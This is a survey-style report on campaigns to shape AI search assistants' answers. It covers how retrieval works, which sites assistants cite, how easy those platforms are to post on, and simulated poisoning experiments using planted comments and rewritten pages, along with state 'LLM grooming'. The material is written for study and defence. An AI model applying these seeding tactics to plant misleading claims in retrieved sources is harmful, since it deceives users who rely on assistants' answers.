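# Coordinated campaigns to shape what AI search assistants say

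## How a search-grounded assistant builds an answer, and who tries to shape it

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot that searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and ByteDance's Doubao all do this for at least some questions. The assistant chooses which pages to use before the reader sees anything, whereas an ordinary search engine gives the reader a list of links to choose from. Anyone who can put text on the pages an assistant reads therefore has some chance of changing its answer, and marketers, fraudsters and governments have all tried.

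AI search assistants have enough users to make influencing their answers worthwhile. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of paid promotion on Chinese content platforms, reports that more than 700 million people in China had tried generative AI by the middle of 2026, and that about three quarters of them use it to answer questions. Engineers call the design behind search-grounded assistants retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a program fetches text, and a language model writes an answer from it.

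### One question through the pipeline

An AI search assistant usually rewrites a user's question before searching. ChatGPT typically turns it into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the initial results. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher asking about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and a follow-up "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user's rough location and saved memories can also affect the wording. Google runs several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A question about which antivirus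 to buy could similarly lead to searches for the year's best programs, free alternatives and complaints about renewal fees.

These queries search an index, which is a store of pages that a crawler has already collected. Google shows a page in its AI answers only if the page is in its index and could appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the few lines of text under a link. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler if they want their pages considered, but it doesn't guarantee placement.

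A search may return whole pages or only snippets, which affects how much of the text the model reads could be planted. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that run many searches and write a long report. Snippets were about 25 words long, while the median full Reddit discussion was about 1,000. A 13-word recommendation would therefore make up a third of what the model gets from a page if added to a snippet, but a little over 1% if added to a full discussion. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so they fall back on snippets there.

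A component called a reranker then scores the candidates for relevance and credibility, as Liu, Hong and colleagues describe it in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), and the language model receives only the selected passages. Systems differ in what they discard. Co-STORM joins the retrieved text and cuts it at 1,000 words per turn of its internal dialogue. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report. A system can therefore select text from a page but discard a sentence planted there.

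The model then writes the answer, and the assistant attaches links. Earlier measurements, which Liu and colleagues review, indicate that these links don't reliably show what the answer rests on, because retrieval, citation and use are separate stages. An assistant may read a page without citing it, or cite a page that contributed little to the text. Researchers therefore measure two rates. The citation rate is the share of answers that cite a planted page. The mention rate, which is presumably what an antivirus seller cares about, is the share whose text contains the planted name or claim.

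### Three ways in

Outsiders can try to influence an assistant's answers through three kinds of material: the text developers use to train the model, the index the search runs over, and the text of pages the search already returns. They cannot directly change the query rewriting, the reranker or the model.

A language model is trained on enormous collections of web pages, and a claim repeated often enough in them may influence its answers even when it runs no search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a popular public archive of web pages, that found content from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such text affects a finished model, because developers disclose little about what they keep and what they discard. A campaign aimed at search instead targets the live web, where anyone can see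 a page appear and check whether an answer uses it.

Search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of getting pages into a search index and ranked near the top, dates from the 1990s. People disagree about whether it is enough for AI search. Google tells site owners that it is, because its AI features draw on the same ranking systems as its ordinary results. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 ranking questions, such as "top 10 most reliable smartphones", to Google Search and four assistants, and found that the assistants' sources had little in common with Google's first ten results. The average overlap (shared sites as a fraction of all sites in either list) ran from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity. Even Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash, searching through Google, reached only 11%. Google's advice and these findings may be compatible. If an assistant sends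 out five queries that the user never typed, its sources can rank well for those queries without ranking for the user's original question.

The remaining option is to add text to a page that already ranks well. Much of what assistants read is user-generated content (UGC), which ordinary account holders can write or edit, such as Reddit threads, YouTube descriptions and wikis. Zhang and colleagues gave the three agents a group of differently worded antivirus questions and looked for UGC pages that were retrieved for at least two of the questions. They found one with Co-STORM, four with OmniThink and six with STORM. Someone who comments on one of those pages doesn't need to know how any particular buyer will phrase the question.

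Slight manipulation can be enough to change an answer, because the model receives only the top few search results. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that a small change in a page's score can move it into or out of those results and change the answer abruptly. The selection is unstable even without manipulation. When the researchers reworded 30 questions without changing the meaning, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of sites every time.

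The model takes these planted claims as evidence. They differ from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in the text for the model to follow, such as an instruction to always recommend a certain brand.

### Exposure, and mention given exposure

Zhang and colleagues write the chance that a planted name ends up in an answer as a product:

*probability of mention = probability of exposure × probability of mention given exposure*

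Exposure means that the search returns the planted text and it reaches the model. Exposure depends mostly on the search engine and on what else the web has on the subject. The other factor depends on how much of the text remains after trimming, how well the claim fits the question, and how readily the model repeats it.

The equation is exact only when the assistant can get the name from no other source. Zhang and colleagues promoted invented businesses and products, and never saw a mention without exposure. For a real antivirus brand, the equation needs another term for the mentions that would have happened anyway, because the model may have learned the name in training or may find it in honest reviews. This is why experimenters like made-up names. Tang and colleagues counted how often assistants named the clients of a real promotion network, and for the same reason they treat their figure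 as an association and not as the effect of any article.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the planting by altering search results before they reached the agent, so nothing false went onto the web. With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM met the planted text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented product in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. On 460 questions about medical supplements, it named the product almost as often once it had met the planted text (46.5%), but it met the text in only 21.5% of runs, so the overall rate fell to 10%. A report on the supplement test could therefore accurately give the rate as about half or one in ten, depending on whether it counted only the runs that met the planted text or all of them.

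A page is more likely to be seen when few others compete to answer the same query. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for searches that turn up little or nothing, often because the query is obscure. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, apply it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". They observe that many more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and that far more pages exist to answer them. Similarly, a great many pages compete to answer "Which antivirus should I buy", while "Is this little-known antivirus safe" may have only three, all by the maker. Some voids are deliberate. Golebiewski and boyd had noticed people building up content around novel terms. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the aim was less to promote one website than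 to surround the term with material that curious searchers would find.

Fame might protect a brand once planted text has reached the model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, now an old model, rank brands and businesses from retrieved snippets, then swapped two of the names throughout the snippets and ran the ranking again. Well-known names shifted by 2.6 places on average and obscure ones by 4.6, a difference the researchers attributed to the model's prior knowledge of the well-known names. But shuffling only the order of the snippets shifted the two groups by 2.3 and 4.2 places, nearly as much. Much of the movement may therefore come from unstable rankings, especially for obscure names, rather than from the model following the altered text.

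### Who does it

Most paid work to shape AI answers promotes ordinary consumer brands. A brand that wants to appear in these answers can rewrite its own pages or hire an agency. The name for this work, generative engine optimization (GEO), comes from a 2024 conference paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that features such as statistics and quotations can affect whether a source appears in an answer. GEO now means writing or placing content so that AI answers cite it, mention it or recommend what it promotes, and agencies mainly sell the placement. The vendors that Tang and colleagues describe write promotional articles and publish them through accounts they control, on platforms that assistants are known to use as sources. Besides household goods, such vendors promote dietary supplements, private hospitals, stock-tipping services and consumer-loan apps, where a bad recommendation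 does the buyer more harm than it would for household goods.

Agencies and academics have been working on different parts of the problem. In most of the academic studies that Wen and colleagues surveyed, the promoted text is already among the retrieved pages, and the researchers test only what the model does with it. In terms of the equation, these studies set exposure at one. Agencies also have to get the text retrieved. Firms such as Profound and AirOps repeatedly put questions to the live assistants, record which pages get cited, and adjust what they publish and where. Their clients pay for both factors in the equation, and they can learn little about exposure from laboratory results on rewording.

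Fraudsters use the same channels. While mapping their promotion network, Tang and colleagues repeatedly found accounts whose article titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, and set them aside as a separate operation. The tactic would appeal to fraudsters because people often ask an assistant for a company's phone number when they need help.

State campaigns are usually called LLM grooming, which means mass-publishing propaganda in the hope that language models will learn it in training or retrieve it. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a February 2025 report on the Pravda network by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. The group was mainly concerned with training data, but pages that a training crawler could collect can also turn up in a search.

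### Where optimization becomes manipulation

None of these techniques is dishonest in itself. Wen and colleagues argue that benign and malicious practitioners both seek visibility, but the benign ones limit themselves to claims that are true and checkable. The American Sunlight Project distinguishes LLM grooming from SEO by its malign intent. That distinction fits the clear cases, but an outsider has to guess at intent. The Project inferred that the Pravda sites were meant for machines largely because they served human readers so badly, and it allowed for other motives, such as saturating the web.

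Falsehood, hidden sponsorship and staged independence are easier to check. An antivirus maker that publishes its real test scores on its own site, in clear prose with a link to the laboratory, is optimizing, but inventing the scores would plainly be falsehood. Hidden sponsorship is subtler, because an accurate article may still mislead readers about why it exists. Chinese and American rules both require advertising to be recognisable as such. Staged independence makes a campaign coordinated. In the network that Tang and colleagues mapped, each article reads like an ordinary one and the accounts give no sign of working together. One client's slogan, which ranks makers of road bikes as "one king and four queens", appeared in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also carries articles. Even if each article were defensible by itself, together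 they would give the false impression that 107 writers had come to the same view, and an assistant comparing sources is likely to pick up that impression.

Google counts attempts to manipulate AI responses as spam under its policies, along with hidden text, pages mass-produced for ranking, and unmarked paid links. The wording on AI dates from 15 May 2026 and applied existing rules without adding new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google allows properly marked paid links, as well as advertorials that address a publication's own readers and don't exploit its search standing.

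Labelled advertising is one disputed case. A reader who opens an advertorial can see the label, but an assistant may repeat a sentence from it without the label. Wen and colleagues want assistants to mark an answer whenever its sources show a commercial tie. They also present the objection that such marks would often be wrong and would lower trust in true statements, so platforms would do better to police spam. They reply that assistants should mark answers only when the signal is unambiguous, such as a sponsorship tag in the page's code. This answers the objection about false alarms, but a sponsorship tag exists only where the advertiser has disclosed the tie, so the 107 accounts would go unmarked.

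Another way to try to shape AI answers is to write pages for machines. Google tells site owners that they need no special style for AI answers, and treats separate pages for every variation of a question as abuse if the main purpose is to manipulate the results. This test depends on the owner's purpose because a shop with forty products may have a legitimate reason to publish forty pages. Google is surprisingly mild about planted praise. Its guide lists "inauthentic 'mentions'" among the things site owners can ignore. Google says that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem" because its ranking favours good content and its filters block spam, but the guide gives no figures to support this.

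## Measurements of which sites assistants cite and who can publish there

Anyone who wants to plant text has to know which sites an assistant reads. The companies that run the assistants don't publish this, so researchers and marketers ask the assistants hundreds of questions and count the sites cited in the answers.

### The favourite sites of ten assistants

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, studied what ten assistants cited in March 2026. Four came from American companies (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six from Chinese ones (Baidu's Wenxin, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi). They wrote 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, split evenly among product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinion. One question was which of two brands of leggings holds up better after 50 washes.

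The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied 6,264 of the citations because it gave about 52 per question, while Qwen gave between six and seven. A combined ranking of domains would mostly reflect Grok's citation patterns, so looking at each assistant separately makes more sense.

The usual measure of concentration is the top-k share, the fraction of an assistant's citations that go to its k most-cited sites. Suppose an assistant gives ten citations in its answers about antivirus programs: four to Reddit, two to a testing laboratory and one each to four other sites. Its top-1 share is 40% and its top-2 share is 60%. In the Fudan map, the top-20 share ran from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to one site, Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao, whereas ChatGPT's most-cited site, Wikipedia, received 3.2%. Someone targeting Wenxin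 would therefore find it much easier to choose where to publish than someone targeting ChatGPT. Concentration also varied by subject, with a median top-20 share of 46.8% for product questions and 30.7% for news.

The researchers compared assistants using Jaccard overlap, which Chen and colleagues also used in their comparison with Google. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited sites. Their two lists together contain twelve different sites, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, the highest of any pair's top-ten lists. The average overlap between top-20 lists across all pairs was 0.201, equivalent to sharing six or seven sites. The average was lower still for pairs of one Chinese and one American assistant. A campaign that works on one assistant may therefore fail on the others, although all ten assistants cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping advice site.

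The overlap is low partly because some assistants rely heavily on their parent company's sites. Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times the share those sites got from the other assistants. Wenxin gave 24.4% to Baidu's sites (13.7 times) and Yuanbao 14.2% to Tencent's (6.3 times). Google may do something similar. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, a study of 11,500 queries found that Google's generative systems favoured content from sites Google owns. None of this proves deliberate favouritism, because a company can index its own platforms completely, while its rivals may have trouble crawling them.

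### Opening an account and posting

A frequently cited site is of little use to a campaign that can't publish there. Liu and colleagues found that between six and ten of the ten sites each assistant cited most let ordinary users publish. They then chose 22 publishing platforms that assistants cited often or widely. In April 2026 they tried to register three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account.

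Fifteen of the 22 sites had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18, review took minutes or there was no visible delay. Because the team looked for popular sites that seemed to let outsiders post, the figure of 15 out of 22 is not an estimate for cited sites in general.

Publishing requirements vary widely between sites. GitHub asked for an email address, and the team found no limit on posts. Baijiahao, which supplies a fifth of Wenxin's citations, asked for a phone number, allowed 15 posts a day and published them within minutes. Anyone can register on Reddit with an email address, but new accounts need karma (points that other users award) before they can post freely, and the risk of deletion is high. Toutiao, the site Doubao cites most, required at least 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article. Yahoo took articles only from partner media.

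These barriers hold back newcomers, but people with established accounts can get past some of them. The promoter whom Liu and colleagues later hired for a live test posted on Toutiao without difficulty.

The researchers call the overall problem a citation-governance gap. An assistant repeatedly cites a site where almost anyone can publish and a separate platform decides what may appear. Reddit's moderators might check whether a comment about antivirus software breaks their community's rules, but they have no reason to ask whether it is good enough to support an answer from Google's AI search.

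Some companies run both an assistant and a platform it cites. Baidu runs the assistant Wenxin and the platform Baijiahao, and ByteDance runs Doubao and Toutiao. Either company could tighten its platform's posting rules or make its assistant cite the platform less, without anyone else's cooperation. When the assistant and the platform belong to different companies, as with Google and Reddit or Perplexity and YouTube, each company can only adjust to what the other does.

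Sites that anyone can publish on also carry plenty of ordinary material, such as broadcasters' videos on YouTube. Liu and colleagues checked sites rather than individual pages, so their figures measure how many frequently cited sites are open to ordinary users, but not how much of the cited material those users wrote.

### How much of it is user-generated?

Estimates of the share of citations that go to user-generated content range from under 1% to about 30%. The studies tested different systems on different questions and didn't all count the same thing.

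Before simulating their attack, Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to two commercial research agents and the three open-source ones. They counted citations to eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. These platforms accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). For the open-source agents, the share ranged from 16.9% to 18.9%.

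The team chose subjects on which people value community advice, such as cancelling a subscription, so the shares are probably higher than they would be for a general mix of questions. This makes OpenAI's three citations even more surprising. Gemini cited each of 102 user-generated pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, 19 times.

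The 30% figure comes from a study of political questions. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about the positions of American and Japanese parties. Three of the four authors work at QueryLift, a Tokyo company. They sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be to publish there. Their low-barrier group includes social platforms, as well as personal blogs and other sites whose owners can write whatever they like. This group made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones, compared with 7.2% of GPT-5's citations on Japanese parties.

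Zhang and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as showing that around 30% of citations on political questions come from user-generated content. The figure is for one assistant in one country, and it counts a campaigner's own website as user-generated content, just as it does a Reddit thread.

The earlier result also dated quickly. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected new answers in May 2026. The low-barrier share was 12.9% for Gemini on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. For GPT-5, which mostly cited the parties' own sites, it was no more than 0.1% in either country. Gemini's American figure had more than halved, but the researchers had written new questions and switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is hard to say whether Google had become more selective about sources. Newer models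 have since replaced all of these models.

OpenAI's systems do cite user-generated content, but they may favour encyclopedias over discussion threads. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), only 18 of 4,932 citations by GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 went to Reddit, while government and medical sites were much more common. Wikipedia, which is user-generated under Zhang and colleagues' definition, was the site ChatGPT cited most in the Fudan map. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), OpenAI's search system cited Wikipedia on 49% of questions.

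Even that is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations that ranks Reddit first across ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries and Perplexity. A site can rank first with a small share of citations, as Wikipedia did on ChatGPT with 3.2%. That would explain some of the difference, though 0.4% still looks low for a top-ranked site. The studies used different questions and different versions of OpenAI's products, and either could explain the rest.

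### AI search compared with Google

Chen and colleagues found that the sites assistants cited overlapped little, on average, with those in Google's first ten results. For more than half of the questions, GPT-4o cited none of the sites in Google's top ten.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its ordinary results, seem much closer to those results. An audit of 55,393 queries, reviewed in *User First Intelligence*, found that about 70% of the sites in AI Overviews were also on the first page of results. Yet the study of 11,500 queries found an average Jaccard overlap below 0.2 between Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

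The two findings can both be right because they use different denominators. Suppose an AI Overview cites three sites, and two of them are among the ten on Google's first page. Then 67% of the cited sites are on that page. But the two lists together contain eleven different sites, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/11, or 0.18. A short list of citations always has a low Jaccard overlap with a list of ten, even when the assistant takes most of its sources from that list.

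Comparing the kinds of source may be more useful to someone deciding where to publish. Chen and colleagues took 300 questions about consumer electronics and had GPT-4o sort the cited sites into three types: brand (a company's own site), social (community platforms) and earned, which is the marketing term for coverage by independent outlets. Google's results were 41% earned, 34% social and 26% brand. The assistants used far less social material:

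| System | Earned | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 1% |

Perplexity and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured earned coverage over social content, but they cited brands' own sites more often, at 39% and 46%. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), an earlier study from the same Toronto group, reported an "overwhelming bias" towards earned media.

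The mix of sources depends on the question. For questions that compare products, such as which budget headphones are best, earned coverage made up 59% to 86% of the assistants' sources. For questions about where to buy something, brands' own sites made up 52% to 68%. An antivirus maker that wants to rank well in comparisons would therefore benefit more from a favourable review on an independent site than from another page on its own site.

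A review site is harder to get into than a comment thread, but how much this preference protects users depends on whether the coverage is independent. Chen and colleagues classified whole sites, but a site that publishes honest reviews can also sell space for promotional articles. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a study of answers about Japan's 2026 election, uses a combined category of "earned/paid press". That category accounted for 46.4% to 60.9% of citations on four assistants, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% for independent institutions.

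Not all AI search products share this preference. *Answer Bubbles* found that AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results both drew on a wider range of community sources than OpenAI's system did. In the Fudan map, Reddit was the top source for Google's AI search. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with access to Google Search, a different product from AI Overviews.

Assistants also tend to cite newer pages than Google does. In consumer electronics, the median ages of the pages cited by GPT-4o, Claude and Perplexity ranged from 62 to 90 days, compared with 130 days for Google's results. The gap was wider for cars. These ages are approximate because the researchers could date only some of the pages, including about 62% of Google's in electronics. Still, a recently planted page may be at less of a disadvantage in AI search than in ordinary search.

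The largest count for China comes from a company with an interest in the subject. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, collected with Aidso, the company's tool for monitoring AI answers. News media received 28.8% of the citations, specialist industry sites 24.1%, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and companies' own sites 12.9%. This is broadly the same preference for third parties, with a somewhat larger share for individual authors. The website and phone app of the same assistant had only about half of their cited sites in common, which is a practical problem for anyone counting citations.

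### Sources that the counts miss

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) replayed the assistants' searches and found that every page ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results. Not every page in the results was cited, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the visible citations as a full record of what an assistant retrieved.

Researchers can log which pages an open-source agent retrieves and which it cites. User-generated content made up 23.4% of the pages that OmniThink retrieved and 18.9% of those it cited, while the two shares were almost equal for STORM and Co-STORM. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for OpenAI Deep Research, which cited user-generated pages three times but may have read many more of them.

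Mochizuki and Noguchi compared the assistants' citations with the top ten results from Brave, a search engine that the assistants don't necessarily use. On questions about the American ruling party, the share of official party pages in Claude's citations differed from the share in Brave's results by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-5, the difference was 22 to 50 points, depending on the country and the party. GPT-5 may be filtering its results strictly or running quite different searches, but we can't tell which from a comparison with Brave.

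Citation counts also include sources the assistant barely used. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark which sentence each source supports, but Zhen and colleagues found that 39.3% of the sources these assistants listed weren't linked to any sentence. In the 2025 study of political questions, low-barrier pages tended to match the wording of the answers less closely than official or academic pages did. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that the most-cited sites aren't necessarily the ones that shape answers most. About 13% of the brand mentions that Zhen and colleagues recorded matched none of the sources cited at the time, so some names may come from the model's training or from pages it read without citing.

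These percentages also depend on which questions the researchers asked. Only the companies know what people ask their assistants, and they keep the logs private. Liu and colleagues gave news and product advice equal weight because they couldn't find out the true proportions. They also asked each question only once per assistant, so their map doesn't show how much the sources change from one attempt to the next. The number of citations also varies between studies. ChatGPT gave an average of 12.6 citations per question in the Fudan map and 14.7 sources per answer in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which asked about politics, health and the environment. OpenAI's search system in *Answer Bubbles* typically gave three.

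Counting the sites that assistants cite doesn't show whether anyone planted the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* classed about 16% of the cited sources it examined as AI-generated, but this doesn't measure planting, since honest publishers also use AI and planted pages can be written by hand. Liu and colleagues advise against labelling any single page as paid promotion without outside evidence. They suggest looking for patterns instead, such as near-identical posts that appear on several platforms at almost the same time, or an account that abruptly changes its subject.

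## Simulated attacks with rewritten pages and planted comments

Campaigners can count cited sites to learn where to publish, but not to learn whether their text would change an answer. Researchers can test that without putting anything on the web. In the simplest tests, they give a language model a question and a fixed set of pages, change one page, and compare the answers before and after. More realistic simulations run a search first, so the altered page may never reach the model.

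### Rewriting one page out of five

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) ran the original GEO experiment, reported in *GEO*. For each of 1,000 questions on subjects ranging from health to games, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had the model rewrite it in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer each version accounted for.

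Their main measure is a page's share of the words in the answer, with early sentences counting for more than late ones:

*weight of a sentence = number of words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)*

A page's visibility is the total weight of the sentences that cite it, as a percentage of the total for all five pages. Suppose an answer about antivirus programs has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page. By plain word count, each cited page has 25%. With the weights, the first page cited has 35% and the last about 17%.

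| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keywords from the question | 17.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| References to sources | 24.6% |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

Stuffing a page with keywords, an old SEO trick, slightly reduced its share of the answer. Adding quotations worked best, raising the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This figure describes only how a model divided an answer among five pages it already had. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, people often recast it as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

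Martinez also points out that the method had no strong check on whether the added statistics and references were true. One rewritten page credited its figures on Swiss chocolate to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and its visibility rose by 132.4%. This makes the method a weaker guide for honest website owners, but it makes the experiment more relevant to campaigns willing to invent their evidence.

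Because the shares add up to 100%, one page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the visibility of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115.1% on average, while that of the top page fell by 30.3%. They saw this as good for small websites, but it would help a campaign just as much if its page barely made it into the results.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried 200 questions on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised average visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. They couldn't choose which web pages Perplexity read, so they uploaded the pages as files and made sure it used nothing else. The test therefore shows that a commercial system responded to the rewrites, but not that it would have found the pages.

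### Later tests of the same rewrites

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven similar rewrites and two new methods on more than 1,900 questions and found that they mostly didn't work. The questions covered six areas, including retail products, video games and news, so there were 54 combinations of method and area. Only three of the 54 produced a statistically significant improvement when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and none did when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them.

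Two of the three successes came from adding a summary to the top of the page, and one came from combining all the rewrites. None came from a single rewrite of the kind Aggarwal and colleagues had tested. The summary moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places in the order of citations, though 61% of products stayed where they were and 12.8% moved down. Putting an unaltered product first in the material given to the model moved it up 2.77 places.

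Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures used. They recorded how early the model cited a page, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues counted words. This probably explains part of it, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any sooner. But Puerto and colleagues also incorrectly state that the position-adjusted scores in the earlier paper generally fell. Those scores are slightly lower than the plain word counts, but for most of the rewrites they are well above the score for the unaltered page. The two teams also used different models and questions, which could explain some of the difference.

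They also found that the gains shrank as more competing pages used the same method, and came close to zero once all of them did. If an agency sold the same rewriting service to every antivirus maker, each would gain very little.

More elaborate rewriting may do better. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system that learns which page features a model tends to favour and rewrites pages to match. It produced consistent gains with Gemini, GPT and Claude models, again with a fixed set of pages. Martinez's review of multiple studies found that the most reproducible influences were a page's relevance to the question and its position among the pages given to the model, and that general-purpose rewriting rules transferred poorly between settings.

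### Relevance against credibility

A page can supply much of an answer's text without determining its conclusion. If one page calls an antivirus program safe and another calls it spyware, the program's maker will care more about which claim the answer accepts than about how many words come from each page.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested models on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected real web paragraphs on both sides and gave a model two at a time, one for yes and one for no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. If a paragraph was paired with eight opposing paragraphs, once in each order, and the model's answer agreed with it in 12 of the 16 trials, its win rate would be 75%.

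The researchers then edited the paragraphs and ran the contests again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised it substantially, even when they added only one sentence and didn't change the evidence. Among unedited paragraphs, those closer in meaning to the question also won more often with every model except GPT-4.

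References helped in the first experiment but not in this one. The two results are compatible because a model could devote more of its answer to a well-referenced page and still reach the other page's conclusion.

Wan and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, showing them only two paragraphs at a time and giving them no option to answer "it depends". They also left out each page's address and date, so the models couldn't see who had published a paragraph and could favor a medical journal over a blog only because of its style. The results are therefore better evidence of how models respond to style than of how they judge credibility in general.

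In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) conflicting information from invented sources of different types. The models preferred information from government bodies and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but the researchers could reverse this preference by repeating the less credible source's information. This matters for seeding because a campaign that can't get its claim into a newspaper can still publish it in many less credible places.

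Newer models may also give too much weight to dates. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on artificial conflicts and found that they followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Both studies used invented material, and neither tested whether a search would have returned it.

### Making the rewritten page compete for its place

According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), testing on a fixed set of pages is still the standard way to compare GEO methods. This makes the comparison clean but overstates what rewriting achieves. If a search returns a page for only one question in ten, adding quotations would raise the page's average visibility across all questions from about 1.9% to only 2.7%. Rewriting may also change how often the search returns the page. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't measure this, but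 they thought their edits were unlikely to affect search rankings.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *SAGEO Arena*. They put 2,700 questions to Google and kept up to 100 results for each, collecting 171,003 pages in total. Their own search system retrieves 100 passages, scoring them by the words they share with the question. A reranker then orders these by relevance, and GPT-5 mini writes an answer from the top ten.

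For each question, the researchers picked a page at random from those that had reached the model. GPT-5 mini rewrote the page without seeing the question, and the researchers then put the new version into the collection and ran the search again. They tried ten rewriting methods, including AutoGEO and most of those from the original GEO paper.

| Version of the page's main text | In the first 20 retrieved | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
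|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Quotations added | 57% | 90% | 47% |
| Statistics added | 57% | 90% | 48% |
| AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |

None of the ten methods raised the citation rate. On average, rewriting lowered it by 6% in relative terms. AutoGEO, which had done well with fixed sets of pages, lowered it the most.

These figures suggest why the two kinds of test gave different results. AutoGEO pages reached the model 58% of the time and were cited 39% of the time, so the model cited about 67% of the AutoGEO pages it received, compared with 50% of the original pages. AutoGEO may well have made the model more likely to cite the pages it received, while keeping many pages from reaching it. The comparison somewhat overstates AutoGEO's benefit, because the pages that got through the search were probably more relevant, and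 the model would have cited them more often anyway.

Some of the losses came from the wording. One rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", which few people would type into a search box. When the researchers switched to a retriever that compares meanings, the average loss at the retrieval stage shrank from 9% to 2%. Small changes in rank also mattered. After reranking, 5.8% of the pages had slipped from tenth place to eleventh, just outside the group that the model reads. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the average citation rate still fell from 77% to 68%.

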